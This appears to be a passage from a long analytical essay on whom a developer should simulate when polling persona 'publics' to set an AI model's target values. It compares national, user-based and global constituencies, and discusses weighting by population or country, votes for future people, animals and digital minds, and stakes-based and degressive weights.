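Miller prefers this principle to the all-affected one but thinks it is sometimes too narrow. He imagines a residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings. It can't force anyone to do anything, yet he thinks every local resident should be able to express a view. Ordinary users of a chatbot may be in the same position as these residents.

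### Members of a people with shared institutions

On a third view, people should have a say if they already share a nation, society or culture. *Who Should Decide* places this view somewhat behind the other two in the current debate, and says those two would both make democracy roughly global.

Song argues that the state is the right boundary because it secures the rights that make citizens equal, provides the solidarity that leads people to listen to one another, and gives representatives a clear set of people to answer to. Miller adds that a stable membership spreads influence, since over a long series of decisions most people will sometimes be on the winning side. This works only if members' interests overlap enough to stop the same majority from winning every time.

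In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), Miller argued that the right boundary depends on the kind of democracy one wants. The closer decision-making should be to pure deliberation, the more the members need to trust one another, and the stronger the case for drawing boundaries around people with a common identity.

Much of this argument doesn't apply to personas. Solidarity matters partly because the losing side has to obey the result, which personas don't have to do. They also don't deliberate when the developer just collects their separate votes. The argument about repeated decisions still applies, because a target contains thousands of comparisons. But it supports a global public as well as a national one, provided that no bloc of countries wins on every question.

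### The case for each public

The best argument for a national public is that people can check it and respond to it. The United States has detailed census files and many opinion surveys, so a developer can test whether its American personas answer as real Americans do. Americans can also debate the result through shared institutions and ask their legislators to change the rules for the company. But this means Americans already have some influence over the company through US law, and a national public would give them a second way to influence it and give foreigners none. Defenders can answer that other governments regulate what companies sell in their markets and could demand a target based on their own citizens.

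A **user-based** public gives a say to the people who use the model every day. The company can contact them and compare the personas with real users. It also doesn't have to guess what people who have never used a chatbot would want from one.

But marketing and prices determine who becomes a user. If the company opened an office in Brazil, its model's values would shift towards those of Brazilians. People who dislike the values may also leave, and so lose their votes. Suppose users are evenly split over how cautious the model should be, the company chooses the cautious side, and a quarter of the other side leaves. The cautious side then has 57 per cent of the remaining users, which would seem to confirm the company's choice. It is also unclear who counts as the user when the customer is a business, since the user of a hospital's model could be the hospital, the doctor or the patient.

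A **global** public has the strongest claim when a model's actions cross borders, because the company can't predict everywhere the effects will fall, and a person's birthplace doesn't make their interests matter less. A global public also doesn't change when the company enters a new market. But the world has no shared institutions through which people could debate or correct the target. Miller doubts that global democratic bodies would make good decisions, but thinks states can sometimes negotiate legitimate international rules.

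Miller also offers a way to use more than one of these publics. He distinguishes the constituency from the domain (where decisions apply) and the scope (which questions a group may decide). When the three don't match, changing any of them can help. A company could narrow the domain by training separate versions of the model for different countries, each with its own national public. It could also divide the scope, so that Americans compare a US carbon tax with other US policies, while a global public compares outcomes such as pandemics or deaths in different countries.

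This division is probably the most defensible arrangement for a model sold worldwide, but it doesn't produce one complete target. The company would still have to choose which public's values to use when comparing a US tax with a pandemic, or leave such comparisons out. Separate national versions could also conflict when a model acts for people in two countries at once.

### Counting people or counting countries

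A global public can weight every person equally or every country equally. The UN Population Division publishes the standard population figures, and its most recent full edition is from 2024. INED's *All countries* uses those data and gives a world population of 8.30 billion. Worldometer's *Population by country* gives 2026 figures of 1,477 million for India, 1,413 million for China and 349 million for the United States. The UN put the Pacific state of Tuvalu at 9,816 people in 2023.

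| Country | One person, one vote | One country, one vote (193 UN members) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 0.52% |
| China | 17.0% | 0.52% |
| United States | 4.2% | 0.52% |
| Tuvalu | 0.00012% | 0.52% |

A panel that counts people equally needs more than 800,000 personas to be expected to include one Tuvaluan. Counting countries equally instead gives each Tuvaluan about 150,000 times the weight of each Indian. In 2023 the 97 least populous UN members, a majority of the membership, together had about 278 million people, or 3.4 per cent of humanity.

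Weighting by people and weighting by country produce weights about 62 percentage points apart in total variation distance, while the Korean resident register changed by 1.6 points over 15 months. Choosing between people and countries can therefore change a target far more than choosing which national count to use.

The next table shows an example with assumed support rates. Outcome X gets 70 per cent support over Y in India and China, 40 per cent in the United States, and 45 per cent in every other country. The weights for users are also assumed, and China's is zero because the company doesn't operate there.

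| Public | India | China | US | Everyone else | Support for X | Utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans, equal votes | 17.8% | 17.0% | 4.2% | 61.0% | 53.5% | 0.09 |
| All countries, equal votes | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98.4% | 45.2% | −0.12 |
| Users | 15% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 47.5% | −0.06 |
| United States only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 40.0% | −0.25 |

X wins only if every human counts equally. If the other rates stay the same, the two global methods give different results whenever support in the remaining countries is between 39.3 and 49.8 per cent.

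"One country, one vote" can also mean that each country casts one vote for its majority's choice, as governments do in the UN General Assembly. Only India and China would then vote for X, giving it 2 of 193 votes, or 1 per cent. The utility difference would be about −2.3, even though 45 per cent of people in most countries preferred X. A developer who weights countries equally should therefore average the countries' vote shares.

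Giving people equal votes can result in unequal values for their lives. Suppose that everyone prefers to save a life in their own country and is otherwise indifferent about nationality. When a global public chooses between saving Indian lives and the same number of American lives, the Indian 17.8 per cent choose India, the American 4.2 per cent choose the United States, and everyone else splits evenly. India gets 56.8 per cent of the vote. With the slope of 0.25 assumed earlier for exchange rates, one Indian life would be worth about two American ones in the target.

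Giving each country an equal vote would make the two lives count equally in this example. An all-American public would unanimously choose American lives, which gives no finite exchange rate. The company could avoid the problem by fixing the equal value of lives as a rule and leaving such questions out of the vote, though it would then be openly setting part of the target itself.

Population shares also depend on whether children are included. Worldometer gives a median age of 29.2 for India and 40.6 for China. India has more people, but China probably has more adults, so an adults-only public would give China the larger share. Within each country, the developer must choose between nationals and residents, as in the Korean case.

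### Whom have real exercises asked?

Organisations have consulted very different publics about AI. The vote mentioned earlier, by about 1,000 US adults on rules for an AI system, was part of Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The non-profit has since run Global Dialogues, a series of international online surveys about AI. Researchers have also published two large datasets of people's preferences about model answers, PRISM and Community Alignment. The 2021 Global Assembly was about the climate and ecological crisis, but it is a useful example of how to draw a small panel from the whole world.

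| Exercise | Participants | Countries | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly (2021) | 100 | Worldwide | Lottery of places, then local recruitment |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 | United States | Online sample of US adults |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 75 | English-speaking crowdworkers |
| OpenAI's survey (2025) | About 1,000 | 19 | People who could read English |
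| Community Alignment (2025) | 15,000 in the related survey | 5 | National samples |
| Global Dialogues (since 2024) | About 1,000 per round | Dozens | Online |

The number of countries in an exercise is a poor measure of how well it represents the world. PRISM has an average of 20 participants per country, and the average is lower outside Britain and the United States, where it included census-matched samples. With 20 people, an evenly split national vote has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Community Alignment covers only the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, which contain about 26 per cent of humanity, but its larger national samples allow more reliable comparisons between them.

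Weights can correct some of these imbalances. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's survey lived in the United States, roughly eight times the country's share of the world population. Giving each American a weight of 0.13 and each other participant a weight of 1.44 would correct the American share but reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 720. The weights would not represent the countries that were left out, or people in the 19 countries who can't read English.

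The Global Assembly came closest to giving every human an equal chance. Its organisers drew locations at random, weighted by population, and local groups recruited candidates there in person, which also reaches people without internet access. On average, a lottery like this would fill 100 seats with about 18 people from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. But 100 people are too few to estimate vote shares precisely, and only about one such assembly in 8,000 would include someone from Tuvalu.

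A developer could choose the personas for a synthetic public the way the Global Assembly drew its members, and use far more personas than the Assembly had members. It would still need real answers from people in the places it drew, so it might pay local organisations to interview them and use the interviews to test or correct the personas.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI*, could find only one attempt to give the public a say in the written principles used to train a model, and it included only Americans. They analysed how the 1,500 participants in the earlier PRISM exercise said an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. Participants meant different things by truthfulness, however. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views.

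The answers were quick, averaging 40 words, and two human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify them (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Participants may still care about values they didn't mention, so the results are better evidence of what comes to mind than of what people would reject in a direct comparison.

The study is also a limited guide to the world's population because it sampled English-speaking crowdworkers, who earn money online in a language that AI companies serve well. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale consider unrepresentative samples a relatively straightforward problem compared with others in training on human feedback. That may be true of adding countries to an online survey, but it is less true of reaching a farmer who has no internet connection and speaks a language the survey isn't available in.

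### Can personas represent the whole world?

Population totals are the easiest part of a global synthetic public. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that the UN used 1,910 censuses to produce estimates for 237 countries and areas. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) warns that most countries' data need correction and some are several years old. The Bureau projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, roughly 100 million below the UN figure, but the two sources give the United States almost the same share, about 4.2 per cent.

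The larger problem is getting detailed data within each country. Multiplying a total by national shares for age and sex gives the right number of young women in Nigeria, but not their religions, languages or jobs, or how these go together. NVIDIA's detailed persona sets cover only seven countries, and the Indian one relies on a 2011 census. A developer would have accurate profiles for some countries and rough ones for others. If the language model fills the gaps with stereotypes, the countries with the weakest data will get the least realistic personas.

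Online surveys can't fully correct this, because about a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet. Those people also write little of the text from which language models learn. Suppose 60 per cent of people online and 40 per cent of people offline support a proposal. An online survey would report 60 per cent support, but the true figure would be 55. Weighting by age and sex would help only as far as those traits explain the difference between the two groups. The personas may be wrong in the same direction as the survey, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either is accurate.

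Most of the tests described earlier simulated Americans, and their results may not hold elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' method, for example, was less accurate for Hong Kong than for the United States. Hong Kong is a rich, well-surveyed city, so errors may well be larger for places that people have written less about.

Country weights can't reduce the errors that Zerhoudi found in every country alike. Errors that differ from country to country partly cancel out.

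Errors in different countries' personas cancel much less when every person counts equally than when every country does, because India and China have so much of the weight. Applied to countries instead of personas, Kish's formula gives an effective number of about 14 countries under equal votes for people, compared with 193 under equal votes for countries. If each country's personas had an independent error of typically 10 points, the global vote would be off by about 2.7 points under equal votes for people and 0.7 under equal votes for countries. A 10-point error in India alone would move the global vote by 1.8 points if people counted equally and 0.05 if countries did.

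A developer that counts people equally should therefore spend much of its budget for human interviews in the largest countries. Seven of them (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) have more than half of the world's people. If the developer counted countries equally instead, it would need to check personas from many small states, where surveys and written sources are often scarcest.

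Language adds errors that larger samples won't remove. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe an international study called the Global AI Dialogues, in which participants broadly agreed that AI used in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took "accessible" to mean good-quality output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. A simulated vote for "accessible AI" would add these answers together as if they supported the same outcome.

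The developer can reduce this problem by describing outcomes concretely, such as "the model adapts each lesson to the pupil". It should also have native speakers translate each outcome and explain what they think it means. It could separate the effect of language from that of nationality by asking the same personas in English and in their own language, then comparing both sets of answers with those of real people in that country. If changing the language moves the votes more than changing the country does, the developer doesn't yet have a reliable measure of how countries differ, and weighting the votes by country won't fix that.

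## Should future people, animals or digital minds have simulated votes?

People who will be alive in 2140 have a stake in the values of today's AI systems, and so do hens on an AI-managed farm, but neither can answer a survey. Digital minds, meaning software that is conscious or has interests of its own, might be able to, but nobody knows whether any exist yet.

Future people, animals and digital minds don't answer surveys, but simulation removes this practical obstacle, at least in form. A developer can write a profile that begins "You are a woman born in Lagos in 2110" or "You are a hen in a barn with 20,000 others", and a language model will output "A" or "B" as readily as it does for a profile of a retired rancher in Wyoming. A developer who accepts that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it can therefore no longer leave these beings out for that reason alone.

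### Three decisions before any vote

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single combined ethical view, although some researchers have proposed that an AI system should act on one. The result of combining people's views depends on three decisions, which he calls standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). For a synthetic public, standing is the choice of constituency, measurement covers the personas and their answers, and aggregation covers the weights and the target.

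Designers have to decide whether to include future people, animals and digital minds before the procedure runs, because no one can vote on who the first voters will be. American women, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers can't "let the AI figure it out", because their decisions determine how the AI would do so.

He illustrates this with self-driving cars, whose energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent in one study, depending on how they were programmed. If a car learns how fast to drive from its occupants, only they have standing, and their shorter journey means more pollution for everyone else. What the car learns also depends on how it measures their values. An environmentalist who drives fast would teach it to drive fast if it learned from her driving, but to save energy if it learned from her answers to a questionnaire.

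According to Baum, the choice of who counts may matter more than the choice between a vote and a fixed moral rule. A self-driving car that gives future people a vote on pollution might drive the same way as one with a built-in rule to protect their welfare.

### Why start with living humans?

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition. Under it, a very powerful AI would act on what humankind would want with more knowledge, more time to think and a longer history of growing up together, wherever those wishes agree. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, based the procedure on the humans alive at the time. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the text obsolete almost immediately, but his reasons for choosing that population still matter.

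Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone alive partly for fairness, because he thought that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also thought it would give rival groups less reason to fight over the initial design. He valued the trillions of people who might live later, but argued that the six billion then alive "carry the seed complexity" from which later values would grow. A later round could change the base, for example by extending citizenship to chimpanzees, if humanity's improved wishes favoured it.

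Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* applies the same reasoning to other candidates. If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve a say, the procedure would give them one even if the designers had left them out. Including animals from the start could be a mistake that cannot be undone. Their improved wishes might also be very strange, such as a wish to rule over other suffering animals. The account leaves out the dead because they cannot protest and the living can choose to add them. It includes infants and uncontacted tribes, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes.

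Arbital concedes that the first two arguments against including animals would equally justify a project whose members consulted only themselves. The remaining argument is that mammals neither support the project nor get angry at being left out. This may help to keep the peace among humans, but it gives no reason to think that beings who can't object, including infants, matter less.

A commenter on the same page disputes that living humans are the obvious group to agree on. A rich person might argue for weighting people by their current influence, a traditional person for including everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children for including future generations.

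Arbital also considers a world in which 90 per cent of people would, even on reflection, approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. The victims would have no vote. Arbital suggests letting the project's contributors reject the outcome and rerun the procedure without counting the wishes of anyone who would ignore others if given unchecked power. This protects the victims only if the contributors care about them, and it gives the contributors an extra say.

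A developer who polls personas can't rely on Yudkowsky's defence, because it depends on improving people's wishes first, and personas are meant to answer as people do now. Arbital also predicts that a small minority who care strongly about animals will prevail over a majority with little to gain from harming them, but a target fitted to votes doesn't measure how much anyone cares. If 95 per cent of personas slightly prefer cheap meat from cruel farms and 5 per cent are appalled by it, the cruel farms score about 1.6 combined spreads higher.

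### Future people

Giving future people one vote each could leave the living with almost none of the total vote. Baum notes that Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years. The table is based on 100 million births a year, fewer than today, and a living population of 8.3 billion.

| Years ahead | Future people | Votes held by the living |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 billion | 45% |
| 1,000 | 100 billion | 7.7% |
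| 1 million | 100 trillion | 0.008% |

With a horizon of a million years, a panel would need about 12,000 personas to include one living person on average. The developer's choice of horizon would largely determine the target, and there would be no official count to check it against. But Baum warns that an AI that gives standing only to the present generation could use up resources and leave later generations to struggle with the damage.

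The choice between outcomes also changes who will exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A large policy affects when people meet and have children, so after a few generations different people exist. Suppose outcome X leads to 12 billion people in 2150 and outcome Y to 8 billion, with nobody in common. If everyone prefers the outcome in which they exist, X wins by 60 per cent to 40 because it produces more voters. If the developer counts only people who would exist under both outcomes, there are no voters.

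Baum describes a similar problem with "posthumans", people whom technology has changed radically. A poll found that most Americans opposed several technologies for enhancing humans, so posthumans may never exist if only present-day humans have a vote. But giving posthumans a vote too would count their wish to exist before anyone has decided to create them.

The developer could avoid part of the problem by representing interests that almost any future population would have, such as a stable climate and protection from pandemics. It could list these interests directly, without simulating thousands of future people to vote for them.

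Researchers in Japan, led by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, have asked living people to speak for later generations, an approach they call future design. In a 2017 laboratory experiment by Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues, groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more money for later groups. In some groups, one member was assigned to represent the later groups. Sixty per cent of these groups chose the option that left more money, compared with 28 per cent of groups without a representative.

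In the town of Yahaba, some groups of residents planned for 2060 from their own point of view, while others imagined living in that year. The groups that imagined living in 2060 gave more priority to demanding long-term projects.

These experiments suggest that speaking for future people makes living people more willing to make sacrifices for them. They provide less evidence that the speakers know what future people will want. In the laboratory, the representative could safely assume that later groups wanted more money. In Yahaba, nobody can check the answers until 2060, and the residents may have done what the role seemed to require.

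A language model would face the same problem with less information. Yudkowsky points out that much of life in 2000 would have horrified people in 1800, and he expects the future to horrify us too. A model trained on today's writing would probably give a persona from 2140 present-day opinions, so counting that persona's votes could add weight to some of those opinions.

### Animals

Animals such as cows and frogs can't answer questionnaires. Baum says that researchers can observe their behaviour or scan their brains, but need sweeping assumptions to infer their values from the results. He suggests measurement by proxy, in which someone who is available describes the views of someone who is not. An absent voter in a human election chooses their own proxy, but an animal can't choose its proxy or object to the result.

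Animals' behaviour provides some evidence of what they want. Welfare scientists have found that hens will push open a heavy door to reach a nest box, and the weight they are willing to push indicates how much they want it. A developer could use these results to score outcomes such as "every hen has a nest box". But the results can't show whether a hen prefers a carbon tax to a rise in interest rates, and a persona that answers this question must be using a human's idea of what is good for hens.

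Votes for animals could still matter a great deal in practice. Baum expects robots to take over more farm work. If they learn only from humans, they could continue the abuse of livestock, or worsen it by replacing farmhands who have some sympathy for the animals. If they also learned from livestock, they might find kinder methods or, in an extreme case, conclude that they should set the animals free.

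The next problem is how much weight each animal should have. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has estimated the welfare ranges of several species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience, compared with the same difference for a human. It combined evidence about traits such as learning and responses to pain with the probability that each species is sentient. Its middle estimates were 0.52 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens and 0.07 for bees. The 90 per cent range for chickens ran from 0.002 to 0.87.

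About three chickens are alive for every human. If the developer weighted votes by welfare range, chickens would have the following shares of the vote in an electorate of chickens and humans.

| Weight per chicken | Chickens' share of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.6% |
| 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.87 | 72% |

Uncertainty about this one number could therefore shift the target more than any choice between national census figures. Adding insects would make this worse, because there are so many that they would dominate the vote even with tiny weights.

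Critics dispute the estimates, partly because the main figures assume that welfare consists of pleasure and pain. The figures also depend on which traits the researchers included and how much each counted. Comparing only neuron counts would give a chicken a weight of about 0.003. People who believe that human suffering matters more than equally intense animal suffering would reject the weights even if the measurements were perfect.

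Using these estimates as voting weights is also a problem because a welfare range measures the most that could be at stake for an animal, not how much is at stake in a particular choice. A hen may have a great deal at stake in the design of her barn and nothing in a primary election, so a third of a vote on each would give her too little say over the barn and too much over the election.

### Digital minds

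Digital minds are software, so whoever controls one could copy it to create more votes. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that fast and cheap copying could let digital minds outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. If a company started with one million copies and doubled the number every month, the copies would outnumber humans after 14 months.

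Governments can change a human electorate too. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to change society's combined values. But a fertility policy takes about two decades to produce an adult, while a company could run extra copies of a digital mind on the day of a poll and delete them afterwards.

The company could also choose how the copies vote by designing their preferences. Shulman and Bostrom note that a designer could create digital minds with very simple preferences, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. A designer could just as easily create minds that prefer lower taxes on their owner.

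*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds, besides being numerous, might think thousands of times faster than humans, need fewer resources to live or feel more intense pleasure, so each could gain more from the same resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper treats a large group's combined claim as a stronger claim by each member. A rule against copying would address the size of the group, but it wouldn't settle whether a mind with more at stake should have more than one vote.

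One such rule would divide a single vote equally among all copies of the same original, so each of k copies would have a weight of 1/k. A company could try to evade this by giving each copy a different favourite colour and presenting them as separate individuals. The developer could then give less weight to minds that resemble one another, but that would also penalise copies that had lived apart for years and become different people, whereas human twins each get a vote.

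Excluding digital minds would avoid the problem but might be morally wrong. Baum compares such exclusion to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority. He also cites Yampolskiy, who argued that developers should never build machines that deserve standing. Baum objects that this could mean giving up some of the most useful AI systems.

A developer could poll an existing language model as itself, without a persona, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they measured the utilities of 23 models. But training shapes a model's answers, so if the developer used them to set the next model's target, it would partly be consulting its own earlier decisions.

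A developer can give a digital mind votes in a synthetic public without building it. They can write one profile and duplicate it a thousand times, and Kish's formula for effective sample size would not reveal the duplicates.

### Who decides how they vote?

A developer simulating living humans can correct each group's share with a census and check the personas' answers with a survey. The developer can do neither for people in 2140 or conscious software. Animals have been roughly counted, but there is no agreement on how much their votes should weigh, and evidence about their preferences covers only a few simple choices. Whoever writes the personas for these three groups therefore largely decides both how much their votes count and what they prefer.

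An experiment with imaginary living people suggests that those preferences may come from the models' own default positions. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies for 100 fictitious Americans and asked four language models how each would vote on various policies. They then asked the models to judge which vote would serve the person best, for example by scoring the effects of each vote over the next 30 years. On policies that divide experts, putting more weight on long-term interests moved the votes towards the models' defaults. GPT-4o agreed with its default in 63 per cent of predicted votes and 83 per cent of those based on long-term interest. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

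Long-term judgement also brought the votes closer to expert opinion on subjects such as climate change and vaccination. The models' defaults already matched expert opinion on those subjects, though, so the result can't show whether the models reasoned well or again just followed their defaults. The models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But these personas at least had biographies that suggested political views, while a description of a hen or a person from 2140 gives a model far less information to move it away from its defaults.

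A developer could test a hen's simulated votes by asking several people with opposing views to write personas for the same hen, then running each persona on several language models. If the votes depended mainly on the writer or the model, they would not be evidence of what the hen wants. If the votes agreed, that would be weak evidence of what she wants, since all the writers would be human and all the models would have learned from human writing.

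### Personas that speak but don't vote

Invented people can still help real people make a decision. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested this at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should reduce its carbon emissions. The students were volunteers already interested in the subject, and no staff or local residents took part.

In a one-hour session, the students split into four groups and drafted questions for a panel of experts while a program transcribed their discussion. GPT-4o then used the transcript to create three personas representing people the discussion had overlooked, such as a maintenance worker or a small local business owner. The students chose a persona and read objections and points they had missed, written from its point of view. They could also request a question from that point of view and decide whether to use it.

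Most of the generated questions went unused, and some students found them too general. But the concerns of small businesses reached the final list. On average, the students rated the tool 6.16 for prompting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.42 for the usefulness of its questions. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, though they had taken part in other discussions that day and there was no control group.

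Fulay and Roy did not ask any real business owners or maintenance workers whether the personas represented them well. They also instructed GPT-4o to include at least one persona with little interest in sustainability, so they had decided part of what the missing people would think. This did limited harm because the students could reject a poor argument. If the personas had voted, an invented opinion would have counted whether or not it persuaded anyone. One student warned that the tool might become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people.

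### Alternatives to a simulated headcount

A developer could reserve a fixed share of the votes for each group. This would stop future people or copied minds from outvoting everyone else, but the share would be arbitrary and the votes would still be invented. A small share can also have a large effect. If future people have 10 per cent of the votes and all vote the same way, they decide the outcome whenever between 44.4 and 55.6 per cent of living people support an option.

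Human trustees could cast the reserved votes instead. Unlike a persona, a climate scientist or a vet can explain a decision, answer critics and lose the position for doing the job badly. But someone has to appoint the trustees, and they may disagree about what animals or future people need. The developer should publish their votes separately so readers can see which results the trustees changed.

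A developer could instead leave these groups out of the vote and constrain the target. For example, it could require that an outcome's score never rises when the only change is more animal suffering. The developer then doesn't have to count the members of these groups, and people still vote on everything else. Such constraints can't settle hard trade-offs, such as how much more people should pay for food to improve the lives of hens. Yudkowsky would object that fixed rules give too much power to whoever writes them. He expected that if he wrote ten rights into an AI, he would get at least three wrong.

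A constraint is at least openly the developer's own moral judgement. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik separate moral aggregation, which combines values and uncertainties, from social aggregation, which deals with disagreement between people. Simulated votes for hens would mix the two, because the developer's view of how much hens matter would appear in the results as public opinion.

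Finally, the developer could count these interests only as far as living people care about them. Researchers can ask real people how much they care and check the personas against their answers. But living people may care too little, and their answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how much people discount future gains and losses, with annual rates ranging from −6 per cent to infinity. At 3 per cent, a loss in 100 years counts for about a twentieth of the same loss today. At −6 per cent it counts for nearly 500 times as much, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing.

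For a target utility, the most defensible choice is probably to give votes only to living people and add a few published constraints to protect everyone else. The questions should include outcomes that affect animals and later generations, so that people can express their concern for them. At least some of the human respondents could first read arguments from trustees or from personas like those in the student assembly. The developer could then measure how much those arguments changed real people's votes.

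## Should every simulated person count equally?

Once a developer chooses a constituency, such as the living residents of one country, matching the panel to a census gives every resident the same weight. This equal weighting is a moral choice that census data can't justify.

The usual justification for equal weights is that people have equal worth. According to *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, political theorists widely regard equal weight for each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy. Equal weights also spare the developer from judging who deserves more weight, and anyone with the official tables can check them. These advantages matter more for a simulated public than for an election, because one company sets all the weights and the simulated people can't complain.

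Oversampling a small group for precision, as described earlier, isn't meant to give that group extra influence. Writing the weight of a persona in group g as a product keeps the two apart:

w_g = (population share of g / sample share of g) × v_g

The fraction corrects for oversampling, and v_g lets the developer deliberately depart from headcount. Suppose a group has 5 per cent of the population and 200 of the 1,000 personas. With v_g equal to 1 for every group, its 200 answers count for 5 per cent of the total. If the developer sets v_g to 2 for this group alone, they count for 9.5 per cent. If v_g is 1 for every group but the developer forgets the fraction, they count for 20 per cent by accident. Publishing v_g separately lets readers see which of these happened.

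### Weights in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning the difference it makes to their interests. Feeling strongly about a decision doesn't by itself justify extra votes. They also reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes, because technical knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests.

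They think equal respect supports weighting votes by stakes better than it supports equal votes. If people with almost nothing to lose can outvote those with a great deal to lose, giving everyone an equal vote shows little respect for the people outvoted. Stakes also explain why a town decides its own local affairs, and why nobody else votes on where a person may live. Stakes are roughly equal in a national election, so the principle gives each person one vote.

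Stakes-based weights also prevent the cycles of majority preference that could arise when different electorates voted on different pairs of outcomes. The numbers below measure how well each outcome serves three people.

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Farmer | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Investor | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose three people with one vote each choose between outcomes A, B and C, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two votes to one. If each vote is instead weighted by the difference between the two outcomes for that person, A beats B by 10 to 3, B beats C by 3 to 2, and A beats C by 10 to 2, so the cycle disappears. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this weighting always prevents cycles if people vote for their own interests, because it ranks the outcomes by the sum of everyone's interests (here 11 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C).

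The developer has to recalculate the weights for every pair. With 1,000 personas and the 12,746 questions put to the simulated assembly, that would mean almost 13 million stakes, which no survey has measured. One might also object that anyone who knew the stakes would already know the best decision and wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they want. This is a good answer for human voters but a weaker one for personas, because the same language model would probably supply both the stakes and the votes, and an error about a group could affect both.

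Another worry about stakes-based weights is that rich people would have stakes everywhere through their property and investments. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, reply that a billionaire may lose millions if a factory isn't built, but it can matter more to a few poor families if building it destroys a site central to their traditional way of life. They admit that some rich people would still have more total influence than some poor people.

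Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would prevent this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. In the example, the patient's three stakes add up to 20, the farmer's to 6 and the investor's to 4. Scaling each total to 1 leaves A in first place and still produces no circle, but C now beats B. Angell and Huseby object that equal totals have little to do with how much control people have over their own lives. In a simulated public, equal totals would stop a developer from increasing a favoured group's influence by claiming that every question matters greatly to it, which may outweigh this objection.

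### Extra weight for small groups

Under degressive proportionality, a larger group gets more votes than a smaller one but fewer per person. The European Union distributes seats in its Parliament this way, giving each country between 6 and 96. For 2024 to 2029, the European Council (2023) gave Germany 96 seats and Malta 6. Germany has about 83 million people and Malta about 550,000, so a resident of Malta counts roughly nine times as much as a resident of Germany.

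These numbers came from political negotiations rather than a formula, as the European Parliament (2023) acknowledged in a resolution of June 2023. It also acknowledged that they don't automatically comply with the degressive rule. The Parliament proposed 79 seats for France. A month later, the European Council's text gave France 81, and gave Belgium and Poland one more each than the Parliament had proposed. The Parliament wanted a permanent formula but thought proposing one was not yet politically viable. The European Council asked for one by the end of 2026.

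A mathematical argument supports degressive weights when each group sends a single delegate. In a yes-or-no vote among independent voters, quadrupling a group's size halves each member's chance of deciding how its delegate votes. The larger group's delegate therefore needs only twice the weight to give its members equal influence. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, reach the same square-root rule for decisions with a range of options, but they find that proportional weights soon become fairer once opinion divides along group lines.

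Personas have no delegates. The developer averages their votes directly, so this argument applies only if each group's votes are first combined into a single group decision.

The other argument is that a small group would otherwise lose too often. Suppose one group makes up 90 per cent of the population and another makes up 10 per cent, and that 60 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small group choose an outcome. If every person counts equally, the outcome wins with 55 per cent. Weighting each group by the square root of its size raises the small group's share of the total weight from 10 to 25 per cent, and the outcome loses with 47.5 per cent.

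But the square-root rule depends on where the developer draws the boundaries. Counting the small group as two groups of equal size raises its share to 32 per cent, while splitting only the large group into nine equal parts returns the small group's share to 10 per cent. Unlike European countries, religious and ethnic categories have no settled borders and can be merged or divided in many reasonable ways. The extra weight also protects the small group poorly, since a group with 25 per cent still loses whenever more than two thirds of the others oppose it.

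### Protecting the worst-off

"Worst-off" can mean the people with the worst lives or those the model serves worst. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem can favour people with bad lives. The developer applies a function f, which rises more slowly as life gets better, to each person's level of interests, and weights each person by how much f would change. If f is the square root, someone whose level would go from 4 to 9 has a weight of 1, while someone whose level would go from 100 to 105 has a weight of about 0.25.

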